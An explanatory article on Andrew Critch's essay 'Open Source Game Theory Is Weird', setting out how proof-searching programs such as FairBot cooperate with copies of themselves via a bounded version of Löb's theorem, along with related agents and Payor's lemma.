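# Andrew Critch's essay “Open Source Game Theory Is Weird”

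## What puzzle does the essay pose, and what does it conclude?

"Open Source Game Theory Is Weird" is an essay of about 600 words by the mathematician Andrew Critch about games between computer programs that can read each other's source code. Critch describes a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, no longer than some fixed length, that the program it faces will cooperate with it, and asks what happens when this program meets a copy of itself. Both copies cooperate if the length limit is large enough, by a theorem Critch had proved the year before. Most people who hear the question answer that both defect, reasoning that each would need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end.

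The essay is on Critch's personal website, undated. Its phrase "last year" suggests that he wrote it in 2017, because Critch (2016) posted the first version of the paper with the theorem, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, in February 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2016) in Berkeley, where Critch was then a research fellow, announced the paper on 31 March 2016. LessWrong's page of posts on the subject, *Open Source Game Theory*, does not list a copy of the essay.

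### Games between programs

An open-source game is a game played by programs, each of which receives the other's source code before it chooses an action. (The name has nothing to do with freely licensed software.) Open-source game theory is the study of how such programs behave towards each other. In the simplest games each program has two actions, C for "cooperate" and D for "defect", and the usual setting for these is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch's 2016 paper uses the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

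| | Other plays C | Other plays D |
|---|---|---|
| You play C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You play D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. A player gets 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated.

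In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write an open-source game as a pair of function calls. Program A takes the text of program B as input and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect), and B does the same with the text of A. The game happens once, so there is no later round in which to punish a defector. A designer can make a program ignore the text it receives, compare it with another text, run it, or search for proofs about it. Each program also has a copy of its own source code, so it can form statements such as "this opponent, given my code, returns C".

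The idea of submitting programs instead of actions predates Critch's work. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a 2025 conference paper, traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Critch and his co-authors start from a 2004 paper by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, which adds a second game on top of the first. In the second game, the players are the designers, and each chooses a program. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer would gain by submitting a different program.

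Two programs that always defect form such an equilibrium, but each designer gets only 1 point. Tennenholtz showed that cooperation is possible too. His program compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. If both designers submit it, each gets 2 points. If one designer submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first designer gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch.

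The test compares the programs' text rather than what they do, so it can reject a program that behaves identically. If one designer adds a comment (a note for human readers that the computer skips) to an otherwise identical copy, the texts no longer match, both programs return D, and each payoff falls from 2 to 1. The same would happen if two designers wrote equivalent programs independently or in different programming languages.

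This weakness led researchers to programs that examine how the opponent will act. Barasz and colleagues (2014) used mathematical logic to build programs that cooperate without needing identical source code and are unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But their programs could search through proofs of any length, which no physical computer can do. Critch's 2016 paper and his later essay deal with programs whose proof search is limited.

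### The essay's example, step by step

The essay contains little of this background. Critch never names the Prisoner's Dilemma, and he doesn't discuss program equilibrium or the argument that defecting always yields a higher payoff. He says the payoffs hardly matter for the example, and asks only what certain programs return when given certain inputs.

The simplest program in the essay is CooperateBot, which ignores its input and returns C. (DefectBot, its opposite, appears in the papers and always returns D.) The second program is FairBot(k), where k is the proof bound, the greatest length in characters of the proofs that the program searches. In outline it works like this:

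```
FairBot(k), given the opponent's source code:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that
        the opponent returns C when given FairBot(k):
            return C
    return D
```

A proof here means a formal proof, a text in a fixed logical language that a machine can check line by line. Critch and his co-authors mention Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, as a suitable system, because statements about programs can be translated into statements about numbers. They call FairBot DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), and their version searches through all strings in alphabetical order. This is extremely slow, since the number of strings grows exponentially with k. But the list is finite, so FairBot(k) always stops and returns one of the two actions. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot(k)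 is also unexploitable, because it returns C only when it has found a proof that the opponent cooperates, and what it has proved must be true.

Critch's warm-up question is what FairBot(k) does against CooperateBot. The answer depends on k. If k is 5, the search fails because no proof about CooperateBot fits into five characters, so FairBot returns D. With the payoffs above, it would score 3 points against an opponent that was certain to cooperate. Once k is large enough for a proof that CooperateBot returns C, FairBot finds that proof and also returns C. Critch and colleagues illustrate the scale with the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects. Ten characters are too few to prove it, but a billion, or around 200,000 pages, are ample in any reasonable proof language, and a hardworking undergraduate could probably write the proof by hand.

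Then comes the real question: what does FairBot(k) return against FairBot(k), for very large k?

Critch offers two hints that seem helpful but lead toward the wrong answer. The first is that FairBot returns C only if it has already found a proof that FairBot returns C, which looks circular. The second is that FairBot cannot fully simulate its copy, because that simulation would have to contain another full simulation, and so on, while k is finite, however large. Critch refers readers who have not yet thought of this to the Wikipedia articles on infinite regress and on stack overflow, the crash that occurs when a program keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. It then seems that a proof of cooperation would have to contain a proof about another proof, and so on without end, so it could not be shorter than k, the search would fail, and both programs would defect.

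"Wrong", Critch writes. For large k the two programs find a "super-weird finite proof of cooperation", and both return C.

### Where the regress argument goes wrong

The tempting argument persuades because part of it is sound, and it is most convincing where it appeals to the finite bound. An obvious way to prove what a program returns is to write out its run step by step to the final output. If this were the only kind of proof, the first successful proof in FairBot's search would have to include a record of the search that found that same proof, so it would have to be longer than itself. No proof of this kind can therefore get the two FairBots to cooperate, and raising k does not help.

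The mistake is the step from "no proof of this kind" to "no proof". A proof about a program need not retrace the program's run. Take a program that adds up the first billion odd numbers. Writing out its run would fill a library, yet a few lines of algebra show that the first n odd numbers always add up to n², and hence that the program will print a 1 followed by eighteen zeros. Of course, this comparison shows only that short proofs about long computations exist. It does not show that there is one for FairBot, whose run depends on which proofs exist. For that Critch needed a theorem, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. (In the essay he describes it more loosely as a generalization of Gödel's theorem.)

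Critch and his co-authors discuss two other ways people try to escape the circularity. They describe these attempts for CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), which is FairBot with C and D exchanged, but the same reasoning applies to FairBot. Some people look for a pattern in smaller values of k, as one would in a repeated game, where the last round determines the one before it. This fails because FairBot(k) searches for a proof about FairBot(k), so what FairBot(k−1) would have done is irrelevant.

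Others notice that both answers seem consistent. If a short proof of cooperation exists, the programs find it and cooperate, and if none exists, they defect. But the programs are deterministic, so only one of these outcomes can occur. For large k, a short proof does exist, and they cooperate. Defection can seem the natural answer because the question looks too tangled for any short proof to settle, and FairBot returns D when its search finds no proof. That reasoning is valid, but it assumes that no short proof exists, which is the point in dispute.

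Two FairBots cooperate only when k is large. At k = 5 they defect against each other, for the same reason that FairBot defects against CooperateBot. Critch does not specify how large k has to be. Once it is large enough, the two FairBots get 2 points each, the same as two copies of Tennenholtz's program, but without comparing texts. Critch describes this kind of cooperation as much more robust because it does not depend on how the opponent's designer happened to write the code.

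### How audiences answer

Critch reports in the 2016 paper that he had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question, and that all of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first. Later in the paper he makes the slightly weaker claim that everyone either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. On that wording, some people may have picked the right answer for a bad reason.

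The 2022 paper adds that the audiences, totaling around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several presentations, had about five minutes to discuss the question in small groups. Around 95% conjectured that the proof search would run out and the program would return D. Their reasons were almost always among those described above, most often the comparison with a stack overflow.

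The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from a speaker's informal counts. Neither paper describes a fixed wording of the question or a systematic record of the replies, and people who discuss a puzzle in small groups do not answer independently. Still, there are only two possible answers, and people who were merely confused would have split more evenly between them. A result as lopsided as 95% suggests that one particular argument misleads nearly everyone, including people who work with programs and proofs for a living.

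### What Critch concludes from it

Critch concludes that such results matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive open-source game theory can be. He also says much more research is needed before people start "building a lot of code-based agents" that can read and write code themselves.

This claim is modest, and the example supports its first part well, because nearly everyone wrongly predicts how a program of a few lines will behave against its own copy. The second part is a judgement about priorities, which Critch states without arguing for it at length. He does not predict in the essay that AI systems will cooperate with each other, or recommend building them like FairBot.

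Five years later he and his co-authors defended the judgement more fully. Economists commonly analyse a game by asking which choices are in equilibrium, and for open-source games that means asking which programs the designers would submit. But to know whether another program would do better, a designer must be able to predict what each program will do. Critch and his colleagues argue that if designers cannot predict the outcome of even one game between two fully specified programs, it makes little sense to model them as being in equilibrium. They therefore call for the study of open-source games whether or not the designers are in equilibrium, which they regard as a broader and more fundamental subject than program equilibrium.

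## Why do two FairBots find a finite proof that they will cooperate?

The outcome of the game between two FairBots depends on a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Another logician, Leon Henkin, had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability has a proof, and Löb showed that it does, according to Inference, an online science review. The LessWrong post *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) points out that "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is a sentence of this kind, because FairBot cooperates exactly when it finds a proof of that sentence.

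### Löb's theorem and its proof

The formula □p means "p has a proof", written as a statement inside the proof system. Logicians can write such statements in arithmetic by encoding proofs as numbers. By Löb's theorem, if a system proves □p → p ("if p is provable, then p"), it also proves p.

Löb's theorem seems odd at first. Anyone who trusts the system to prove only true statements accepts □p → p for every p, yet the system can prove □p → p only when it can also prove p. If p is 0 = 1, then □p → p is equivalent to the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the system is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is why Critch's essay could describe Löb's theorem as a generalization of Gödel's.

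Suppose first that FairBot has no limit on proof length. It searches through all proofs and returns C as soon as it finds one that its opponent cooperates. Let p be "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If p has a proof, the search eventually finds it and FairBot returns C, which makes p true. The proof system can derive this implication, □p → p, from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves p.

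The theorem's own proof needs three properties of □, which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists. If the system proves A, it also proves □A, because checking a finite proof is a computation that the system can carry out. The system knows that proofs of A → B and of A combine into a proof of B. And it proves □A → □□A, which is the first property restated inside the system. With these, the argument has five steps:

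1. Build a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, the agents cooperate", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p).
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → p has one too, by step 1, and so does □Ψ, by the third property. Together they give a proof of p. So □Ψ → □p.
3. The agents' code gives □p → p. Chained to step 2, this gives □Ψ → p.
4. But □Ψ → p is just what Ψ is equivalent to, so Ψ is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are themselves a proof of Ψ, so □Ψ holds, and by step 3 the agents cooperate.

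There is a standard way to build self-referential sentences like the one in step 1. We start with the template "if the sentence you get by filling the blank in ___ with its own quotation is provable, the agents cooperate", and fill its blank with a quotation of the template itself. The result is a finite sentence that refers to itself.

Ψ can't be used to prove an arbitrary statement p, such as "the moon is made of cheese". Critch's LessWrong post *Löb's Lemma* separates out the part of the argument that doesn't use the agents' code, and that part establishes only that Ψ is provable exactly when p is. A comment there compares Ψ with Curry's paradox, the sentence "if this sentence is true, then p", which would prove any p. Ψ has "provable" where Curry's sentence has "true", so step 2 ends in □p, not p. Getting from □p to p takes step 3, which works because the agents are programmed to cooperate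 when they find a proof that they will. No code makes the moon's composition depend on finding a proof in this way.

The five steps use only one fact about the agents, which is that they cooperate if a proof of cooperation exists. This holds whichever proof FairBot's search finds and however long it takes, so the steps don't need to follow the search. No proof has to contain another, because □Ψ is a short sentence that means only that some proof of Ψ exists. Step 5 supplies that proof once the rest of the reasoning is complete.

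### Programs that have to stop

Barasz and colleagues used this argument in 2014 for what they called modal agents, whose rules are formulas about what can be proved about their opponents. FairBot has the simplest interesting rule, and they proved that a FairBot with no limit on proof length cooperates with itself. Another of their agents, PrudentBot, runs a second proof search, which lets it defect against CooperateBot. Their algorithm finds the result of any match between modal agents in finite time, and Critch and colleagues describe it as fast enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

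The algorithm halts even though the agents may not. Against DefectBot, the unlimited FairBot has no proof to find, so it searches forever and never returns D. FairBot(k) does stop, but it doesn't satisfy the premise of Löb's theorem. The theorem requires □p → p, while FairBot(k)'s code guarantees only □ₖp → p, meaning that a proof of at most k characters leads to cooperation. Even if the premise held, the theorem would show only that a proof of some length exists, and FairBot(k) couldn't use one longer than k characters.

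Applying the argument afresh for each k would not obviously help either, since the proof might grow along with k and always stay just out of reach. Critch's solution was to treat k as a variable and to prove the result for all large k at once. Write □[n] p for "p has a proof of at most n characters". The parametric bounded Löb theorem is then:

```
If the system proves, for all k > k₁:    □[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)
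then, for some threshold k₂, it proves,
for all k > k₂:                          p(k)
```

Here p(k) is a statement about the number k, and f is an increasing, computable function that sets the length limit. Critch proved the theorem in the 2016 paper and published a version in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

The proof system must extend Peano Arithmetic, or otherwise be able to represent numbers and computable functions and express statements about proofs and their lengths. It must allow abbreviations, so that a proof doesn't have to repeat a long expression in full. It must write numbers compactly, as binary notation does, so that naming k takes about log k characters. Checking a proof inside the system must not take too much work. The 2022 paper assumes the simplest case throughout, where the work of expanding and checking a proof is proportional to its length.

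In that case, by the 2016 definition, f grows fast enough if it eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log k, such as 10 log k or a million log k. Critch and colleagues word the definition more loosely in 2022, requiring only that f(k) exceed *some* positive multiple of log k. Taken literally, that is too weak. If f(k) were a thousandth of log k, no statement that names k would fit within the limit, let alone a proof of one. The condition "if there is a short enough proof" would then never be met, so the premise would hold even for false statements, and the theorem would prove them. This slip doesn't affect FairBot, because its limit is k itself, which satisfies both definitions.

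Repeating the five steps with a length attached to every box shows the reason for log k. For FairBot, f(k) = k. Suppose Ψ has a smaller limit, say √k, so that Ψ(k) is equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most √k characters, then p(k)". In step 2, such a proof of Ψ(k) turns into a proof of p(k) whose length is at most some multiple of √k plus some multiple of log k. For large k this is less than k, so the search finds the proof and step 3 still works. Step 4 then yields one proof that Ψ(k) holds for every large k. That proof has a fixed length, and adapting it to a single value of k adds a multiple of log k, so for large k the total fits within √k. Ψ(k) therefore has a proof within its own limit, and p(k) follows.

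### FairBot(k) against FairBot(k)

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBot(k) returns C when given FairBot(k)". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds one, because it tries every string up to that length, and it returns C. So □ₖp(k) → p(k), and the system can verify this for all k at once, because the code differs only in the value of k. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, and the system proves that p(k) holds for every k above some threshold.

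That is a single proof with a fixed length of N characters. A few more lines substitute a particular FairBot's k for the variable, which gives the statement that FairBot needs. For k = 10¹², these lines repeatedly write out a number of about 40 binary digits. Suppose, for illustration, that N is ten million and each binary digit adds a hundred characters in total. The finished proof is then 10,004,000 characters long, well within FairBot(10¹²)'s limit of a trillion. Raising k to 10²⁴ would double the characters needed to write k, from 4,000 to 8,000, but multiply the limit by a trillion. If the notation wrote k as k strokes, the proof would never fit. FairBot may find a different proof of the same statement first, but it would return the same result.

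Nobody has replaced the invented figures with real ones. Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2022 paper gives a numerical threshold. The 2022 paper poses the mirror-image puzzle for CUPOD with k = 10¹², but proves its answer only "for k large". A trillion characters is probably enough for an argument that takes about a page in a textbook. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem. Levine suggests first running a bounded proof search in a weak system for two concrete agents and tabulating the least k at which they cooperate. The problem statement also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument", which implies that some detail of the derivation needed fixing, but it doesn't specify which. The survey also mentions *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*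 (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which rederives FairBot's cooperation with itself from a bounded Löb theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, again for large k.

### Opponents that are not copies

So far both programs have been identical, so they could have cooperated by comparing their source code. The theorem is useful because it also applies to programs that differ. Critch calls an agent with parameter k "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The proof can be up to k characters long, plus an allowance G that grows with the length of the opponent's source code. The allowance is there because a proof about a program has to refer to that program's code, so a fixed limit would exclude some opponents just because their code is long.

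Any two G-fair agents cooperate with each other if their parameters, which need not be equal, are both large enough and G grows fast enough to allow for the resources needed to check proofs. The argument is nearly the same as before, but p now stands for "both agents cooperate". A short proof of p contains a proof that the first agent cooperates and a proof that the second does, so each agent has the proof it requires about the other. Both therefore cooperate, which makes p true. That a short proof of p makes p true is again the premise of the bounded theorem, and the argument doesn't require the two programs to look alike.

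Tennenholtz's program defects if the opponent's designer has added one comment to the code. For a G-fair agent, the comment only makes the opponent's code slightly longer. The opponent can also be written in another programming language, or go through the candidate proofs in a different order. But Critch and colleagues stress that FairBot rewards only legible cooperation, meaning cooperation that it can verify within its limit, so it defects against an opponent with tangled code even if that opponent was going to cooperate.

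Cooperation based on Löb's theorem is also very sensitive to the strength of the players' proof systems, according to *Comparing Payor and Löb*, a post from November 2025. If one player reasons in Peano Arithmetic and another in a slightly stronger system, that difference alone can determine whether they cooperate, even though a sensible person who trusts one system would trust both. Cooperation is therefore much more robust to differences in the players' code than to differences in the axioms they reason from.

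### The search for a simpler proof

It is possible to check every step of Löb's proof and still feel that the rabbit was in the hat. The trouble is Ψ, a sentence about little besides its own provability, which has no obvious counterpart in anything the agents do. Critch and colleagues admit as much, and conjecture that Löb's theorem has another proof that does without Ψ because the proof as a whole refers to itself. It would go roughly like this:

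1. The present proof establishes p.
2. Hence p has a proof: □p.
3. The premise is □p → p.
4. Hence p.

They had human institutions in mind. Two organizations that have inspected each other's rules could sign a document saying that both will cooperate, and the statement would come true because each has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. In *Open technical problem*, a November 2022 post asking readers for such a proof, Critch adds that documents refer to themselves all the time, but sentences that refer only to themselves are rare and strike people as weird. He calls the proof "Quinean", after quines, programs that print their own source code.

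The conjecture is harder than it looks, because Line 1 cannot check the whole proof by copying out every line. The proof would then contain itself and three more lines. It has to refer to itself indirectly, as a quine does by carrying a compressed copy of its own text, and setting up that reference takes much the same work as constructing Ψ. Critch notes that self-referential proofs of this kind can be constructed *with* Löb's theorem, so they are possible, but using that construction to prove Löb's theorem would be circular. *Löb's Lemma* doesn't meet the challenge either, because it still uses Ψ, although it makes the usual proof shorter and easier to remember.

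A different way round came from James Payor. His lemma, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* in February 2023, is that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, it proves x. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". In a follow-up post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the narrow sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The premise is then that the group cooperates once it has verified its own trustworthiness. The whole derivation is six lines:

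| | Statement | Reason | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic alone | A group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | From 1, inside □ | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Premise | Verified trustworthiness leads to cooperation |
| 4 | □x → x | From 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | 4 has just been proved | It is verifiably trustworthy |
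| 6 | x | From 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

The proof of Payor's Lemma doesn't use Ψ or the third property of □. Critch counts about six lines, compared with roughly 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. He uses the lemma to show that three agents cooperate if each follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that, if everyone could verify that everyone cooperates, everyone would". *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* instead counts the levels of "I imagine you imagining me" needed before defection becomes contradictory, which is two for Payor's argument and four for Löb's.

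Payor's lemma does not settle the 2022 conjecture, though. Critch had asked for a new proof of Löb's theorem, and the lemma is a separate theorem with a different premise. FairBot's code supplies □x → x. To use the lemma directly, one has to write a different program, which looks for a proof of □x → x instead of a proof of x. According to *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026), however, the new condition is logically equivalent to the old one. A July 2026 follow-up to the Kripke-frame post, "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot", reaches the same conclusion. So Payor simplified the proof without finding a new kind of agent. The equivalence also depends on Löb's theorem, so carrying the short proof over to the original FairBot requires Ψ again.

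The equivalence also assumes no limit on proof length. For programs that halt, the two conditions may require proofs of different lengths, so the lengths would have to be recalculated. When a reader of the February 2023 post asked about a bounded version, the reply was a conjecture that if x is provably equivalent to a certain statement about short and long proofs, then x has a proof of medium length. The reply included an apology for not writing out the calculations.

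## What happens to dominance reasoning, and which other outcomes are surprising?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Yet two FairBots cooperate, and neither designer could gain by submitting a program that defects. This is consistent with the dominance argument, which compares actions, because the designers are choosing programs.

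Game theorists say that D "strictly dominates" C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the dominance argument for defecting requires players to know only their own payoffs. The argument holds the opponent's action fixed while the player's own action varies, but FairBot's action depends on the program it reads.

A designer who knows that her opponent will be FairBot(k), for some large k, cannot get the 3 points that make defection tempting. If her program defects against FairBot, there is no proof that it cooperates, so FairBot defects and she gets 1. If her program cooperates and a proof of this fits within k characters, FairBot cooperates and she gets 2. If it cooperates but its code is too complicated for such a proof, FairBot defects and she gets 0.

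For large k, the simplest programs earn the following against each other:

| Your program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |

DefectBot earns more than FairBot against CooperateBot and less against FairBot, so neither dominates the other. DefectBot also earns more against a "troll" in Duclaux and colleagues' library, which cooperates with every program, even DefectBot, unless the opponent's source code is exactly FairBot(k)'s. Against the troll, DefectBot gets 3 and FairBot gets 1.

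### Two machines in separate rooms

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses FairBot to challenge causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers simultaneously. The first has proved that the second will cooperate, so it is about to print C, and nothing the second prints can change that. On causal grounds alone, the second should therefore print D and collect 3 points instead of 2.

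Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible because FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. The second FairBot does benefit from being a cooperator, but through its source code, which the first FairBot read before either had computed an answer.

The case resembles Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Taking both boxes always adds a thousand dollars, yet people who take only the closed box usually leave richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers remain divided over this problem and over the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact replicas. FairBot has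 the predictor's role, but the only error it can make is failing to predict its opponent's cooperation.

Critch is right about what can happen, but causal decision theory has a partial defence. FairBot just runs a proof search and prints the result. Its designer is the one who weighs consequences, and her choice of program causally affects the other machine, which reads it. A causal decision theorist can therefore recommend submitting a program that provably cooperates. The theory does worse when the program itself applies it in choosing what to print. Such a program would print D, FairBot would find no proof that the program cooperates, and both would get 1.

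### Is it still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

One can accept all of this and still deny that it has any bearing on the Prisoner's Dilemma, because choosing a program is a different decision from choosing an action, just as playing a hundred rounds is different from playing one. Ordinary game theory works for the choice of programs. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player gains by changing only their own, and Critch describes a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the "meta-game" of choosing programs. In the table above, two FairBots are an equilibrium, and so are two DefectBots. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then a pair of programs that always play those actions is a program equilibrium. Access to source code adds cooperative equilibria, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too.

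Open source code adds information to the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though that game is already one of "complete information". The term means only that the players know the rules, the available actions and each other's payoffs. Chess meets that condition, yet chess players don't tell each other the reasons for their moves. Some people misread the term and go as far as saying that open source code adds nothing.

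Critch and colleagues also make a subtler argument, that Nash equilibrium already relies on transparency between players. In a game played once, a Nash equilibrium requires each player to expect the other's choice correctly, and something, such as a discussion or a mediator, has to produce those expectations. They argue that players who can come to understand each other that well could instead reveal binding commitments and do better. This is persuasive for games with several equilibria, where players must somehow settle on one, but weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can choose D without any idea of what the other will do.

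The objection is therefore right about the logic. FairBot refutes neither dominance nor Nash equilibrium, and Critch's 2016 claim that classical game theory is an inadequate framework for such programs is too broad. But Nash reasoning about programs starts from a table of outcomes, which must first be worked out. Filling in one cell of the small table above, FairBot against FairBot, required a new theorem, and other cells are just as hard to guess.

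### Programs that search for something else

CUPOD(k), which is FairBot with C and D exchanged, searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. CUPOD never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent will too. FairBot lacks this guarantee. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily.

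Two CUPODs defect against each other when k is large. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with C and D exchanged: a short proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded Löb theorem applies. When k is too small for any proof to fit, the two CUPODs cooperate and get 2 points each, so a longer search gives each of them one point less. A longer search has the opposite effect for FairBots. When k is large, the outcome depends on the action a program takes after finding a proof, because only finding a proof can make the proved statement true. The action it takes after a failed search doesn't matter.

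Critch and colleagues warn that two firms may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection, and that becoming transparent to each other could end the cooperation. They suggest that an organisation should adopt FairBot's rule before it becomes transparent. This is an analogy, since firms do not search for formal proofs.

Another of their programs, CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation"), looks for a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, so will you". Two such programs cooperate for large k, although one might expect neither to go first. A few more lines turn a proof that both cooperate into a proof of the conditional each is looking for, and they cooperate when they find it. The authors leave room for the extra lines by applying the bounded theorem with a limit of k/2 instead of k. The same argument shows that CIMCIC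 and FairBot cooperate with each other.

DIMCID ("Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection") is meant to avoid exploitation. It searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, you will defect", and defects if it finds one. In an exercise marked "easy", the 2022 paper gives (C, C) as the outcome when DIMCID plays CooperateBot, which seems obvious because CooperateBot never defects.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong for large k, because DIMCID defects against every program, including CooperateBot. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, so "if I cooperate, you will defect" is provably true, and DIMCID finds that proof and defects. "DIMCID defects" is therefore another statement that a short proof would make true, and by the bounded Löb theorem it is true, whatever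 the opponent does.

So the outcome against CooperateBot is (D, C), and a program designed for self-defence exploits an opponent that always cooperates. CIMCIC avoids this outcome because a short proof of its own defection would make it cooperate. The paper that sets this exercise spends much of its length explaining such traps, which is rather good evidence for Critch's claim that open-source game theory is weird.

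### FairBot against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they could not prove it. Swapping C and D turns each program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument is not a proof because swapping C and D in the programs does not swap them in the proof system. A proof about C might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof about D, and so fit within the length limit when the other does not.

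Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by constructing a proof system that treats C and D alike. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. If you exchange the two symbols throughout a valid proof, you get another valid proof with the same number of symbols. The argument then runs as follows:

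1. FairBot(k) searches for a proof that CUPOD(k) returns C against it.
2. Exchange C and D everywhere in that statement, including inside the programs. FairBot turns into CUPOD and CUPOD into FairBot, so the new statement is that FairBot(k) returns D against CUPOD(k). This is exactly what CUPOD(k) tries to prove.
3. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable.
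5. Both searches therefore fail, FairBot returns D, and CUPOD returns C.

Unlike the results that rest on Löb's theorem, this one holds for every k. FairBot gets 3 points and CUPOD gets 0. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Oddly, both statements are true, but neither has a proof of at most k symbols.

The third step depends on the symmetry of the proof system. Formal arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the symbols for C and D leaves an ordinary number unchanged. So the authors had to design program names that become the names of the mirror-image programs when the symbols are exchanged. In a system that writes C as 0 and D as 1, one search might succeed while the other failed. Both programs would cooperate if only FairBot's search succeeded, and defect if only CUPOD's did. The theorem doesn't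 rule this out for systems without the symmetry, and it assumes that both programs have the same k.

### PrudentBot and the cost of proving that a search failed

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so it gets 2 points when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) regard this as FairBot's main flaw. Critch and colleagues add that the flaw also matters in a population of programs. DefectBots benefit from CooperateBots, so a program that drives CooperateBots out also makes it harder for DefectBots to survive.

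The proposed remedy is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds proofs that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

FairBot should pass the second test, because it defects against DefectBot. But it defects because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that even one statement has no proof would prove the system consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore run the second search in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. With this change, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and remains unexploitable.

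A 2014 paper said that interested readers could construct bounded versions of all its agents. In 2022, Critch and colleagues were less sure, and listed a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. The difficulty is that PrudentBot(k) needs a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot(k) does defect against DefectBot, because no string of up to k characters proves that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can prove this defection without any extra axiom, by checking every such string, but that proof would be exponentially longer than k.

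The proof that a search has failed can be too long for that search to find. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a contrary program that looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So the search fails and the program defects, even though no proof within the limit shows that it will.

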